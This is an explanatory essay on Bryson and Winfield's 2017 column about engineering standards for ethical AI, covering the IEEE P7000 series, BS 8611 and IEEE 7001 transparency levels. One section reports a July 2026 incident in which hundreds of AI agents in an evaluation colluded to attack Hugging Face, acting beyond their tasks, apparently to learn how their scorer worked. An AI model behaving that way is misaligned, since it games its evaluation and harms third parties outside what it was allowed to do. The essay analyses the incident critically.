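# Joanna Bryson and Alan Winfield on engineering standards for ethical AI

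## The 2017 article, its authors and the IEEE programme

In *Standardizing Ethical Design for Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems*, Bryson and Winfield (2017) proposed that engineers handle ethical concerns about AI much as they handle safety concerns, by agreeing on written standards and checking products against them. The article is a four-page column in the May 2017 issue of *Computer*, a magazine of the IEEE Computer Society. Joanna Bryson was then a computer scientist at the University of Bath, and Alan Winfield a professor of robot ethics at the University of the West of England. Both belonged to the IEEE standards programme that the article describes.

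The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) is a professional body that had over 400,000 members in more than 160 countries in 2016. Its Standards Association publishes technical standards, including the one behind Wi-Fi. A standard is a published consensus among its drafters on how something should be done. A product complies when someone can show that it does what the standard prescribes.

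Governments write few standards themselves; most are written by national bodies such as the British Standards Institution, international bodies such as ISO, and professional associations such as IEEE. The IEEE Standards Association authorises a project, a working group drafts the text, a wider group votes on it, and the association's board approves the result for publication. Any expert may contribute to a working group, but voters must pay either an annual membership fee or a fee per ballot, according to the *IEEE* page of StandICT.eu, a European project that tracks standards.

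None of these bodies can pass laws, so most standards are voluntary. A firm can sell a radio that ignores the Wi-Fi standard, but that radio will connect to few other devices. Laws and contracts can make a voluntary standard a practical requirement, either by demanding compliance or by accepting it as evidence that a firm took care. Ethics standards lack the commercial incentive that spread Wi-Fi, because a care robot that cannot explain its behaviour may still work and sell.

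### The authors and the Principles of Robotics

Bryson came to ethics from building artificial agents. Her CV lists a 2001 doctorate from MIT, on engineering complex agents from modules, and degrees in artificial intelligence and psychology from Edinburgh. She taught at Bath from 2002 until January 2020 and has since been Professor of Ethics and Technology at the Hertie School in Berlin, a private university for public policy. Her research group studied transparency, which was also a subject of her committee work, and two of her doctoral students at Bath, Robert Wortham and Andreas Theodorou, wrote their theses on it between 2014 and 2019. Winfield worked at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory and by 2016 had spent some years on robot ethics.

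Bryson and Winfield had already co-authored a text. In September 2010 the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), which provides most of the UK's public money for robotics research, held a retreat with its counterpart for the arts and humanities. According to Elektor's *Ethical Robots and Robot Ethics*, Winfield co-organised the retreat's workshop on robot ethics. *Principles of robotics* (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, 2017) recounts that the participants drew up five rules, which went online in 2011 but were not published in a journal until 2017. The paper lists its fourteen authors alphabetically, with Bryson second and Winfield last.

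The group contrasted its rules with Isaac Asimov's three fictional laws of robotics, which are addressed to robots as though they were people. Boden and colleagues addressed their rules to the humans who design, sell and use robots, because they held that a robot is a tool and that responsibility for it must always lie with a human being. Their second rule begins: "Humans, not robots, are responsible agents." The fifth is that it should be possible to find out who is legally responsible for any given robot. The group had car registration in mind, and suggested either a public register or a searchable online licence for each robot. Liability could still pass from one person to another, or fall on designer and user jointly, but an injured person could find out whom to approach first.

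The fourth rule forbids designers to exploit vulnerable users by deception and requires that a robot's "machine nature should be transparent". Boden and colleagues worried that the maker of a toy or companion robot might claim that it has needs, which its attached owner would then have to pay to satisfy. They found this rule the hardest to put clearly and debated its wording at length. Transparency here means that people can find out what a machine is and what its makers built it to do. Bryson and Winfield later asked for something more demanding, an account of why a system made a particular decision.

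One of the other two rules bars robots designed mainly as weapons, except for national security, and the other treats robots as products that must be safe and secure. In its commentary on product safety, the group already asked the robotics industry to adopt or develop public standards and tests as soon as possible. The British Standards Institution incorporated the principles into BS 8611, its 2016 guide to the ethical design of robots.

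### The Global Initiative and *Ethically Aligned Design*

IEEE launched its Global Initiative in April 2016 to see that every technologist is "educated, trained, and empowered to prioritize ethical considerations" in designing autonomous and intelligent systems. In *Ethically Aligned Design*, a blog post named after the programme's first publication, Winfield (2016) welcomed the initiative for its reach, since most earlier efforts in robot ethics had been national. He also liked that it belonged to the Standards Association, and he called the EPSRC principles its "modest but influential predecessor".

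The first version of IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* (2016) came out on 13 December 2016 as a request for public comment. More than a hundred contributors had written it, mostly by telephone conference, in eight committees:

- general principles
- embedding values into autonomous systems
- methods for ethical research and design
- the safety of artificial general intelligence and superintelligence
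- personal data
- autonomous weapons
- economic and humanitarian issues
- law

Each committee set out issues and candidate recommendations. Bryson and Winfield put the total at about 60, while a later IEEE background note gives over 80. Some issues were questions of principle, such as how to ensure that autonomous systems do not infringe human rights. Others were complaints about the profession. The committee on design methods, for example, listed the absence of ethics from degree programmes, poor documentation, the use of black-box components and a lack of "ownership or responsibility" in the technical community.

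The organisers also asked each committee to look for issues that a new standard could address. This request links the discussion document to the P7000 series, IEEE's family of standards projects on ethical concerns. The P marks a draft, and IEEE drops it on publication. Work on the document and the standards overlapped. IEEE authorised P7000 in June 2016, half a year before the document appeared, and P7001, on transparency, six days before it appeared.

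Winfield co-chaired the General Principles committee, whose four headings were human rights, responsibility, transparency, and education about misuse. According to the catalogue record of IEEE (2022), the working group for the P7001 standard was formed in direct response to a recommendation in the general principles section. Winfield also chaired that working group, and Bryson took part in it.

From 2016 to 2019 Bryson co-chaired, unpaid, the committee on affective computing, which deals with machines that detect, influence or display emotion. The committee was not one of the original eight, and its chapter appeared in version 2 of the document in December 2017. IEEE attached a disclaimer saying that the recommendations are the opinions of committee members and not positions of IEEE.

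The last part of IEEE's *Affective Computing* chapter concerns systems with emotions of their own. The committee accepted that synthetic emotions may help people and machines collaborate by creating empathy. It feared that people would identify with the machine and give it too much money, time and, above all, trust, without realising that engineers can wall off or remove a synthetic emotion. It therefore recommended that nobody treat commercially marketed AI as a legal person or market it as one. It also recommended that sellers be as transparent as possible about the AI being a designed artefact, at least at the point of sale and in the documentation. Some applications, such as emotional therapy, may need to be opaque while they run, but the committee asked that responsible parties still be able to inspect how they work.

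The committee supported its recommendations with a bolder claim. It held that there is no coherent sense in which anyone can make an engineered AI suffer, because engineers could avoid any such feeling at the design stage, and that AI therefore cannot carry moral agency or responsibility as humans do. As written, the argument is flawed. If engineers can always leave suffering out, they never need to build a system that suffers, but it does not follow that a system built to suffer would feel nothing. The advice to sellers does not depend on this point, because a buyer who mistakes a product for a person can come to harm whether or not the product feels anything.

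The rest of the chapter covers several kinds of emotional influence:

- **Nudging**, or subtly steering a user's behaviour, should require explicit consent and a data log, with extra protection for children.
- **Deception** is in general acceptable only for the benefit of the person deceived. The designer must justify it to an external authority, and the user must have opted in and know the context in which the system may deceive.
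- **Intimate systems**, sex robots among them, call for regulation and not a ban. They should not isolate users from human company.
- **Organisations** that automate should keep some human employees at every level of decision-making.

An assessor could check many of these conditions, such as the presence of a consent step or a log. The committee also wanted systems to adapt to the values of each community they enter, which would be much harder to test.

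### The column and its definitions

Chuck Walrad, the editor of the standards pages in *Computer*, wanted an article, and John Havens, the executive director of the Global Initiative, passed the request to Bryson and Winfield. They wrote an overview for working engineers, with no experiment or new data. They begin by noting that AI has been in industrial use since at least the 1980s, when expert systems checked circuit boards and credit card transactions. They then consider three fears: that AI will outcompete humanity, that it will destabilise society, and that it will erode privacy and liberty. They dismiss the first because superhuman skill at chess or arithmetic has produced no "machine ambition", and take the third most seriously because they think AI's special power lies in what it does with personal information. They go on to explain what standards are and discuss BS 8611 and the IEEE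 drafts, with P7001 as a case study. They say little about the professional accountability of engineers, which both have treated at more length in other work. They close by admitting that they cannot say with certainty that the situation is in hand, but as members of the Initiative they are "optimistic that the right steps are being taken". They were judging their own programme, which had not yet finished a standard. The University of Bath's research portal lists 215 citations for the column.

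Bryson and Winfield use unusually broad definitions. They define intelligence as the capacity to do the right thing at the right time, where doing nothing would be worse. This requires the ability to perceive contexts for action, to act, and to associate contexts with actions. They point out that plants meet this definition because they perceive the direction of light and respond to it. Most people also expect something intelligent to be cognitive, meaning that it can learn new contexts, actions and links between them. Bryson and Winfield define AI as any artefact, typically digital, that shows any of these capacities.

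A robot is an artefact that senses and acts in the physical world in real time. By that definition a smartphone is a robot, since it has microphones and sensors that detect when it is turning or falling. Strictly, autonomy is the capacity to act as an individual. Social animals have it in degrees, because families, employers and governments all influence what a person does. In the technical sense, a system is autonomous if it can sense the world and select an action specific to its present context, a definition that would seem to include a thermostat.

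Bryson and Winfield call these definitions well established but concede that not everyone uses them. The definition of intelligence is broad enough to include a plant turning to the light, which supports their argument that an intelligent product is still a product and that the usual tools of engineering apply to it. They add that the actions of an autonomous system are "ultimately determined" by its designers and operators, so calling a system autonomous in their sense does not move responsibility from the maker to the machine. But such broad definitions do not help a standards writer decide which systems to cover, since a rule for every system that is autonomous in this sense would include many household appliances.

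### What became of the four drafts

Bryson and Winfield named four standards in preparation. P7000 was to set out a design process based on values, P7001 to define testable levels of transparency, P7002 to give one overall method for managing privacy, and P7003 to deal with bias in algorithms. All four are now published and active, according to the catalogue entries for P7000 (IEEE, 2021), P7001 (IEEE, 2022), P7002 (IEEE, 2022) and P7003 (IEEE, 2025).

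| Draft in 2017 | Published as | Project authorised | Board approval | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P7000, design process | IEEE 7000-2021 | 30 June 2016 | 16 June 2021 | 15 September 2021 |
| P7001, transparency | IEEE 7001-2021 | 7 December 2016 | 8 December 2021 | 4 March 2022 |
| P7002, data privacy | IEEE 7002-2022 | 7 December 2016 | 9 February 2022 | 19 April 2022 |
| P7003, algorithmic bias | IEEE 7003-2024 | by May 2017; again on 21 September 2023 | 11 December 2024 | 24 January 2025 |

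The transparency standard took five years and a day from authorisation to approval. The bias standard took longest. Horizon, the research institute where working group chair Ansgar Koene was formerly a fellow, called it a "7-year journey" in its notice *IEEE P70003 Standard on Algorithmic Bias is published!* The standard seems to have become less ambitious in that time. In 2017 its stated aim was to ensure that developers address and eliminate negative bias, but IEEE now describes processes that "help users address issues of bias". Large language models came into general use while these standards were in draft or soon after, so the standards reached a market quite different from the one in which drafting began.

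IEEE 7000 became an international standard in November 2022, when it was published as ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000 (ISO, 2022). IEEE's standards on AI ethics and governance have been free to read since January 2023 (IEEE, 2023), which removes one common obstacle to using them. An IEEE standard becomes inactive if nobody revises it within ten years. IEEE 7001 will reach that limit at the end of 2031, and its working group has no revision under way.

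The programme continues as "Global Initiative 2.0", which its executive committee agreed on in 2023. IEEE presents the change as a turn from mitigating risks towards building safety in from the start. The plans include a possible new family of standards for generative AI and a campaign to make the existing 7000 series better known, which suggests that IEEE thinks too few people use the series. IEEE has since renewed the Initiative. It also sells certification through CertifAIEd, which assesses AI systems for transparency, accountability, privacy and bias. IEEE (2025) describes CertifAIEd as a programme for both products and personnel.

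IEEE is still drafting new standards. Its list of authorised projects, *PARs Under Development*, includes P7022, on trustworthy generative and agentic AI in businesses, and P7027, on safety and trust between people and robots in homes and schools. IEEE has also finished documents that address the concerns of Bryson's old committee. IEEE 7014-2024 covers machines that emulate empathy, and a companion document, IEEE 7014.1-2026, extends it to general-purpose AI systems that act as a user's partner.

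## Can an ethical concern be written as an engineering standard?

Bryson and Winfield's column moves quickly from what AI is to the standards that IEEE was drafting, and readers have to assemble the argument in between. It needs four premises:

1. AI is an artefact, and the people who design and operate it ultimately determine what it does.
2. The concerns that are both realistic and specific to AI are social ones, above all the use of personal data to predict and control people.
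3. Standards make good practice checkable.
4. Engineers can write ethical concerns in the form of a standard.

Bryson and Winfield argue at length only for the claim about social concerns. They build the claim about artefacts into their definition of autonomy, and the claim about checking into their definition of compliance. To show that ethical concerns fit the form of a standard, they offer one published standard and four drafts as examples.

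### What designers determine

If designers and operators determine what a system does, a standard can be directed at them, and they can change the system to meet it. Bryson defends the second point in *AI & Global Governance*, a piece for the United Nations University, arguing that engineering AI for accountability is both possible and desirable.

However, people who determine what a machine does may not foresee it, as one of Winfield's own experiments shows. *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't* (Winfield, 2025) describes a small robot that his team programmed with a version of Asimov's first law, which forbids a robot to harm a human or to let one come to harm. The robot carried a simulator of itself and its surroundings. Every half second it simulated about 30 possible next actions, scored the danger of each outcome from 0 to 10, and used the scores to choose what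 to do. When a second robot, standing in for a person, headed for a "hole" in the floor, the first robot intercepted it on every run. The team then sent two stand-ins towards danger at once. The rule contained no instruction to dither, but on many runs the robot did so because it could change its decision every half second. On one run both stand-ins fell in, although the robot could easily have reached one of them.

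Learning makes it harder for the people responsible for a robot to predict what it will do. The 2016 edition of BS 8611, the British guide to the ethical design of robots, addressed this problem. According to a trade article, *BS 8611:2016, ethical design and application of robots*, the guide's drafters recognised that identical robots may learn in different ways and come to pose different risks, so they wanted designers and operators to have a way to identify such changes in each robot. This keeps people responsible for a robot without assuming that they know in advance what it will do. The premise about artefacts is sound as a claim about responsibility but weaker as a claim about prediction, and anyone who writes a standard needs some prediction to decide which hazards to cover.

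### Machine ambition and the July 2026 incident

Bryson and Winfield dismiss the fear that AI will take control of human resources and drive our species to extinction. They argue that "mere intelligence is no more of a direct threat than mere strength", because superhuman skill has produced no "machine ambition". Their examples of such skill are chess, arithmetic, transcribing speech and reading lips, and they add that books have outdone human memory for centuries.

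Bryson and Winfield take the social concerns more seriously. Political polarisation tends to accompany inequality, though they say it is unclear which causes the other. New technology could make inequality worse by removing barriers, such as distance, that used to support a varied economy. Personal data worries them most. Past domestic spying went along with harms ranging from prejudice to pogroms, and today anyone with a bill, a contract or a credit history leaves a lasting record. Machine learning can use those records to predict what people will do or prefer, which could make it possible to control or persecute them. When they were writing, there were allegations that campaigns had used AI to find and target swing voters in the 2016 US election and the UK's referendum on EU membership.

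The argument against worrying about takeover is much weaker than the argument for worrying about data, which does not depend on it. The column's examples are systems that engineers built for narrow tasks. A chess program cannot act outside chess, so its lack of ambition is poor evidence about systems that write and run programs on a network.

In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for the evaluator METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that agents joined even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks, and that their main motive seemed to be learning how an automated scorer worked.

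These agents did harm in pursuit of something as modest as a passing score, without the kind of ambition the column had in mind. Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, called such agents rogue "in some sense" in a discussion published by AIhub (2026). He compared them to a program that its user cannot kill before it damages the file system. The incident was far less serious than human extinction and does not show that a takeover is likely, but it does show that agents can be a direct threat without ambition.

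Bryson and Winfield could reply that people set the conditions for the incident. Wijk and colleagues report that the agents that first looked for ways to cheat had usually received impossible tasks by mistake, and that they found one another through a software repository OpenAI had made available to them. On this view, the incident was an engineering failure, and better engineering is the remedy. This reply is a good account of who is responsible, and it points to faults that a standard for test environments could cover. However, it does not explain how anyone would have foreseen hundreds of agents cooperating on an attack that nobody had asked for. A check before sale would not have helped either, because the agents attacked during testing.

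Bryson and Winfield have both held to their general position. *We should not be privileging the singularity hypothesis*, an older article by Winfield for the *Guardian*, compares fears of the singularity to worrying about the misuse of faster-than-light travel, which nobody has invented. In June 2025 Winfield told an audience in Swindon that AI itself poses no existential threat, and added, "I fear human stupidity much more than artificial intelligence." He spent most of that talk on the energy AI consumes and the workers who label data and screen violent content. Earlier in 2025 he had welcomed a conference's call for mandatory reporting of AI incidents, which he had lobbied for. A reporting rule would suit a case like OpenAI's because it applies whatever the agents' motives were and whether or not anyone foresaw the harm.

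In *Gates joke here, maybe "Bryson at the Gates of Dawning AI"*, Bryson (2026) responded to a phrase in an essay by Bill Gates about a credible plan for slowing AI down. She wrote that regulators could charge corporations "a fortune" if they fail to make their products "governable, maintainable, and safely usable". Her proposal puts the whole cost on the company, which fits her view, given in an interview with Gulan's *Your Strength Is Your Aggregate GDP × Your Motivation to Stay Unified*, that it "isn't useful to think of AI as any kind of actor". Unlike a checklist, a financial penalty can also apply to a failure that nobody had listed.

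### Implicit and explicit ethical standards

Standards clearly make good practice checkable for ordinary products. In *Ethical standards in Robotics and AI* (2019), Winfield noted that ISO alone listed 22,482 published standards, with separate ones for manual and electric toothbrushes. He argued that every standard is implicitly an ethical standard. Safety standards, such as ISO 13482 for personal care robots, rest on the principle that products should do no harm. ISO 9001, on quality management, reflects the idea that shared good practice improves quality, and the Wi-Fi standard reflects the benefits of equipment that works together.

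Winfield defines an explicit ethical standard as one that addresses a clearly articulated ethical concern. Those who apply it should be able to remove the potential for unethical effects, or failing that reduce it, or at the very least reveal it.

The distinction makes an ethics standard seem less odd, because its drafters state openly the kind of principle that other drafters leave unsaid, but it does not make the standard easier to write. Implicit standards work well partly because somebody has already translated the principle into things engineers can measure, such as the force of a robot's arm or the timing of a radio signal. A committee writing about deception or dignity has to make that translation itself, and people may reasonably disagree with the result.

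Winfield thought the attempt was overdue. In December 2017 he counted ten sets of ethical principles for robots and AI, seven of them published that year, and found that most shared the principles that systems should do no harm, respect privacy and leave responsibility with humans. "Principles are not practice", he wrote, and he saw standards as the next step. By 2019 the IEEE programme had fourteen working groups, whose subjects ranged from fail-safe design, which was close to conventional engineering, to rating the trustworthiness of news sources, which was far from it.

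### One hazard, two methods

BS 8611 treats ethical concerns as potential sources of harm. The 2016 edition lists 20 ethical hazards and risks in four groups: societal, application, commercial and financial, and environmental. The societal hazards include loss of trust, deception, infringement of privacy, addiction and loss of employment. For each hazard, it suggests ways to reduce the risk and to verify or validate those measures. Winfield calls this procedure ethical risk assessment and compares it to a university research ethics committee's review of an experiment.

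The British Standards Institution (BSI) withdrew the 2016 edition of *Robots and robotic devices* in March 2023 and replaced it with BS 8611:2023, which it revised to help users identify ethical risks better. BSI (2023) describes ethical hazards as broader than physical ones because they also include psychological and social hazards, and leaves the safety elements to safety standards. The new edition covers a robot's whole life cycle and costs £232.

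In Bryson and Winfield's description of the draft IEEE 7000 standard, developers find out what matters to the people a product will affect, turn those values into product requirements, and keep each requirement traceable to the value behind it.

Suppose a care robot will live with an elderly woman and has a camera to detect falls. Designers using BS 8611 would begin with the hazard, infringement of privacy, and ask how the camera could cause it. The robot might film a visitor who does not know about the camera, or send pictures from the bathroom to staff at a care company. The designers could reduce the risk by having the robot process images internally and delete them at once. To verify that measure, an engineer could record everything the robot sends over the network. To validate it, the company could ask users whether they feel adequately protected and can tell when the camera is on.

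Designers using IEEE 7000 would first ask what matters to the people the robot affects. The woman may care most about her dignity, and her daughter about learning quickly of a fall. The company could require the robot to send an alert after a fall but never a picture from the bathroom, and record that the ban on pictures protects the woman's dignity. If an engineer later proposes sending video to reduce false alarms, colleagues can look up why the company banned pictures.

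A ready-made list can alert designers to a hazard that no user would think to raise, such as addiction, but they need consultation to learn how much this particular woman minds being watched. The results of consultation depend on who is consulted, and the company can easily forget the visitor in front of the camera. With either approach, an assessor could check that the company did the work and that the robot meets the resulting requirements. An ethical concern can therefore be written as a standard, at least as a procedure with records and tests. It is much harder to check whether the company struck the right balance between the woman's dignity and her safety.

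### Why anyone would comply

Such work costs money, and because the standards are voluntary, a company can usually decline to do it. BS 8611 is only guidance, not a code of practice. Winfield suggested four ways ethics standards might still spread.

Licensing is the strongest way to enforce a standard. An authority that licenses a safety-critical system can demand compliance before anyone operates it, and Winfield named the draft standards on transparency and fail-safe design as candidates. This works only where a licensing authority exists, and most software needs no licence. Public procurement reaches further. Without a new law, a government can make compliance a condition of a contract, and the main contractor then has to demand it from its own suppliers. Winfield thought this would suit the standards on privacy, bias and the handling of employees' or students' data.

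The other two routes depend on persuasion. Professional bodies such as IEEE and the Association for Computing Machinery have codes of ethics, and Winfield expected their members to press employers to adopt ethical standards. But an engineer who does so takes a personal risk, and the employer can refuse. Winfield also thought that compliance could give a firm a market advantage, especially with ethically aware consumers. This requires buyers to understand what compliance means, and firms to gain more from complying than from merely sounding ethical. Bryson has doubts about the second condition. When Gulan asked her about a summit on "AI for Good", she said she worries about "ethics washing", the use of ethical language as publicity. In the same interview she called enforcement an enormous problem, even for the European rules that she finds persuasive.

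### What a standard cannot certify

European law applies this idea to a harder case, using technical standards to help protect fundamental rights such as privacy and freedom from discrimination. Gornet and Maxwell (2024), in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, argue that nobody can certify respect for such rights the way an inspector certifies a product's safety, because whether a system violates them depends too much on context and a judge must ultimately decide.

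Fairness is their main example. COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to predict whether an offender will commit another crime, penalised African Americans by one measure of fairness and was fair by another. Mathematicians have shown that a system often cannot satisfy several such measures at once, so a committee that writes one of them into a standard is making a choice that normally belongs to lawmakers and judges. The method of summarising errors also matters. One measure of facial recognition compares the groups for which a system works best and worst, but a slight change in the settings can change the result greatly. An average across all groups is steadier but can hide that the system works very badly for one of them.

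Gornet and Maxwell also object to thresholds. Standards for physical products often include one, such as how much heat a material must withstand. Gornet and Maxwell consider thresholds nearly impossible for AI at present, partly because its behaviour is probabilistic. This reason is not convincing on its own, since they also mention safety standards that set a permitted error rate for a machine's components. They argue more convincingly on legal grounds that a threshold for unfairness would amount to a permitted amount of discrimination, and that a company that met it could declare its system "fair enough" and stop trying to improve it.

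They also doubt that the drafters have the standing to make such decisions. Industry dominates the standards bodies, and groups that represent consumers or workers have no official right to take part in ISO's work. The public may then read too much into the resulting standard. European consumers often take the CE mark for a guarantee of quality. It is a manufacturer's declaration that a product meets EU rules, and seriously defective breast implants and glucose monitors have carried it. This is also a problem for Winfield's market route, because buyers who misunderstand a mark may reward a firm for protection that it does not provide.

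The objection is less serious for BS 8611 and IEEE 7000 than for any scheme that certifies an outcome, because neither standard depends on a fixed level of acceptable harm. It was more serious for the 2017 draft on algorithmic bias, which aimed to eliminate negative bias, than for the more modest standard that IEEE published. Gornet and Maxwell still see plenty of useful work for standards. Drafters can agree on a vocabulary, define the available measures, and describe how to run a risk assessment or what an ethics board should do. They can also require companies to disclose their results in a comparable form. They should not choose which measure of fairness applies in a given case, or decide how much accuracy a company may give up to satisfy it.

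For the care robot, a standard could therefore specify how to count the falls the robot misses and the images that leave the house, and require the company to publish both figures. It could not set the number of missed falls that would justify a camera in the bathroom. A regulator or court would have to decide that, and could use the published figures to do so.

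## Transparency in testable levels: the IEEE 7001 standard

Bryson and Winfield based the draft transparency standard on a "radical proposition": whatever an autonomous system decides, people should be able to discover the reason for it. They wanted accident investigators to have something like an aircraft's flight data recorder, and thought it should be illegal to operate an autonomous system without one. The published standard keeps the proposition. Its general principle, according to IEEE, is that people should always be able to understand why and how a system behaved as it did. But IEEE 7001 is voluntary, so it cannot make anything illegal. It gives companies scales for scoring a system, and a system can move part of the way up each scale without explaining any of its decisions.

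Winfield, Booth and colleagues explained the design in *IEEE P7001* (2021), while the standard was still a draft. The University of the West of England's research repository lists 21 authors for the published standard, including all thirteen who wrote the paper. The list includes Bryson's former students Theodorou and Wortham, but not Bryson herself.

### Five groups and five levels

The drafters found no agreed definition of transparency, so they wrote their own. They define it as a transfer of information from the system or its designers to a stakeholder. The information must be honest, relevant to the causes of some action or decision, and in a form meaningful to the person receiving it. Since the information can come from designers, a manual or a record of design decisions can also provide transparency. Explainability is the part of transparency that non-experts can use.

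The standard names five groups of stakeholders, each with its own needs:

- Users need to know what the system is doing and why, so that they can predict what it will do next.
- Bystanders and the general public need to know that they are dealing with a machine and what data it collects.
- Safety certifiers need evidence of how the maker tested the system. At higher levels this can include source code and the origin of training data.
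- Accident investigators need to trace what happened and, ideally, how the system reached its decisions.
- Lawyers and expert witnesses need to interpret the investigators' findings, and may also want proof of the maker's quality management and ethical risk assessment.

Each group has its own scale from 0 to 5, and a system can score high for one group and low for another. Transparency is not a physical quantity like energy consumption, but the drafters reasoned that an investigator's view of an accident can range from nothing to a detailed timeline, and that they could set thresholds in between. Each level therefore describes a property, and an assessor decides whether the system demonstrably has it. Level 1 is what a well-designed system already offers or could easily offer. The drafters deliberately set the higher levels beyond common practice.

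Their 2021 paper left level 5 for users undefined. In *Mind The Gap*, Schor, Norval and colleagues (2024) give a definition from a later draft, which they found did not differ significantly from the published standard. The investigator levels below are the drafters' abridged version for robots.

| Level | End users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Little or no transparency | None |
| 1 | Accessible information about how the system works and behaves, such as a manual | A recording of the robot's surroundings before and during the accident |
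| 2 | Interactive training material, such as a simulation | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and actuator outputs |
| 3 | A brief explanation, on request, of what the system has just done | A log that follows an open or industry standard and includes high-level decisions |
| 4 | A brief explanation, on request, of what the system would do in a given situation | A log that also gives the reasons for those decisions |
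| 5 | A continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs and context | Tools from the designers for visualising the log |

The investigator levels are cumulative, so a robot at level 4 also meets levels 1 to 3. The user levels are not cumulative, so a designer can meet level 2 without meeting level 1 by offering a simulation instead of a manual.

### The ethical black box

In 2017 Winfield and Marina Jirotka, a computer scientist at Oxford, proposed that every robot should carry an "ethical black box", the equivalent of a flight data recorder. IEEE 7001 calls this device an event data recorder and describes its functions only in general terms. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) sets out a much more detailed specification as a first draft for discussion. Level 3 for investigators depends on a standard of this kind, and none existed for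 robots in general when the drafters wrote their 2021 paper.

The box collects data from the robot's sensors, motors and controller. Data flow only from the robot to the box, so recording cannot affect what the robot does. When the memory is full, new records overwrite the oldest. One record identifies the robot and must give the name and contact details of the person responsible for it. This requirement is close to the EPSRC group's 2010 request that an injured person be able to find out whom to approach.

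The draft is less strict about recording what the robot was doing. Camera images, motor positions, sensor readings, and the field for a decision and its reason are all optional. Apart from the robot's clock time and some housekeeping data, an operational record can be empty, so a manufacturer could follow the specification exactly and still leave an investigator with no reasons for the robot's decisions. The box is also meant to help a robot answer a user who asks "Why did you just do that?", but, as a footnote acknowledges, the robot would then have to read its own box, which breaks the one-way rule.

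### A toy bear and a hospital vacuum cleaner

The drafters' main worked example is RoboTED, a fictional teddy bear that recognises a child's face, tells stories, crawls, and holds conversations through a chatbot on a remote server. Winfield and Winkle (2020), in *RoboTed*, had already assessed the bear's ethical risks. They rated its lack of data logs a high risk because, if the bear harmed a child, it would be hard or impossible to find out how. They added a recorder inside the toy that keeps only the last few hours of data. The transparency assessment assumes that the maker has fitted this recorder.

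RoboTED meets levels 1 and 2 for users. Parents get a manual that covers addiction, deception and misplaced trust, and shows them how to check that the company has deleted personal data. Parents and children also get an interactive online guide. Nobody can ask the bear why it did something, so it does not reach level 3.

The bear meets level 1 for the general public because it announces that it is a robot whenever it wakes up. A visitor learns that the bear is a machine, but not necessarily that its eyes are cameras. The bear meets level 2 for certifiers because it has passed a European safety standard for electric toys and they can read how the maker validated it. It also meets level 2 for lawyers because the maker can show them the ethical risk assessment.

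The recorder meets level 2 for accident investigators. If RoboTED told a story that terrified a child, the log could show what the child said and what the bear answered. But the bear's words came from the chatbot on the server, and nothing at level 2 would explain why the chatbot produced them.

The second example shows how to use the standard before a product exists. A fictional company, nextVac, wants to make robot vacuum cleaners for hospitals and writes down the level it needs for each group before it starts the design. It chooses level 3 for investigators, explaining that a log of the robot's reasons is not essential because the robot has few behaviours and does not learn. Writing down this justification lets critics challenge it later. By the same reasoning, a system that has many behaviours or learns should reach level 4.

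### Do people understand a robot better when they see its decisions?

Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2017), in *Improving Robot Transparency*, tested this on people with no training. Their small tracked robot roamed a pen looking for humans. Its program ranked six drives, including roaming, avoiding obstacles and sleeping to save battery. Sensor readings determined which drive could take control. A screen could show the drives and highlight the active ones.

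In an online experiment, 45 people watched a five-minute video of the robot and then described what it was doing and why. The 22 who saw only the robot averaged 1.86 out of 6 for accuracy, and the 23 who also saw the display averaged 3.39. The researcher who marked the answers did not know who had seen which video. The team then repeated the test with 55 adult visitors to a Bristol science centre, who watched the robot in person. The averages were 1.89 without the display and 3.52 with it, and the share who felt they understood the robot's objective rose from 50% to 89%.

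Differences this large are unlikely to be chance (p = 0.0065 online and 0.0013 in person). The in-person result is weaker evidence than the online one because the researchers turned the display on and off for periods of the day, and the visitors who came while it was off happened to be eight years older on average. Even with the display, people scored little more than half marks. Some science and engineering graduates thought the robot was mapping the room, and one suspected it might throw something into a bucket. In a later experiment, described in Wortham and Rogers's *The Muttering Robot*, a robot that spoke its decisions aloud improved understanding about as much as the display had.

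Explanations can also make people too confident. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, gave eleven data scientists a model, a dataset with planted faults and one of two popular tools for explaining a model's predictions. Only four noticed that the researchers had replaced some people's ages with the average age, and only one noticed duplicate job categories. In a follow-up survey of 197 data scientists, few could accurately describe what the tools' charts showed. Participants leaned towards putting the model into use even when they had noticed something suspicious or the researchers had shown them nonsensical explanations, though more experienced people did so less. Kaur and co-authors (2024) later cited several other studies, of lay users as well as specialists, in which people misused such tools or trusted them too much.

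The two sets of results are compatible, because Wortham and colleagues measured whether people understood a simple robot, while Kaur and colleagues measured whether specialists could catch errors in a complex model. The drafters knew of the 2020 study and listed overconfidence among their difficulties, but their test does not address it. The test checks only whether a feature is present, not how it affects users, so a "why" button that left users badly overconfident could still earn level 3.

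### Weaknesses and the drafters' replies

A system complies with IEEE 7001 if it reaches level 1 for only one group. A robot with a decent manual and nothing else would qualify. Winfield and colleagues say that a claim of compliance alone would be misleading, and that a company should report its score for every group and use an ethical risk assessment to decide which scores are high enough. This is sensible, but a buyer who sees only the word "compliant" will not know that the scores exist.

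The drafters admitted that the upper levels called for methods that were not ready in 2021, both for the "why" and "what if" functions for users and for verifying systems that learn. They had chosen to push designers to improve rather than reward existing practice. Neural networks are the hardest case, because engineers can inspect every part of a network and still not understand its behaviour. The drafters were unsure whether to call such a system transparent. They also disagreed about whether a plain log is enough. An explanation is easier to follow than a log, but it is the system's own interpretation of events and may introduce errors. The drafters argued that even a poor score is useful because it shows where a system falls short.

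Transparency also conflicts with privacy and security. An explanation from RoboTED might reveal something personal about the child who owns it, and secrecy is often the first defence against attackers. The drafters again rely on risk assessment, and want companies to tie their transparency scores to established standards for information security. The hospital vacuum cleaner avoids part of the problem by logging no personal data, but a companion robot could hardly leave out personal data and still record what happened.

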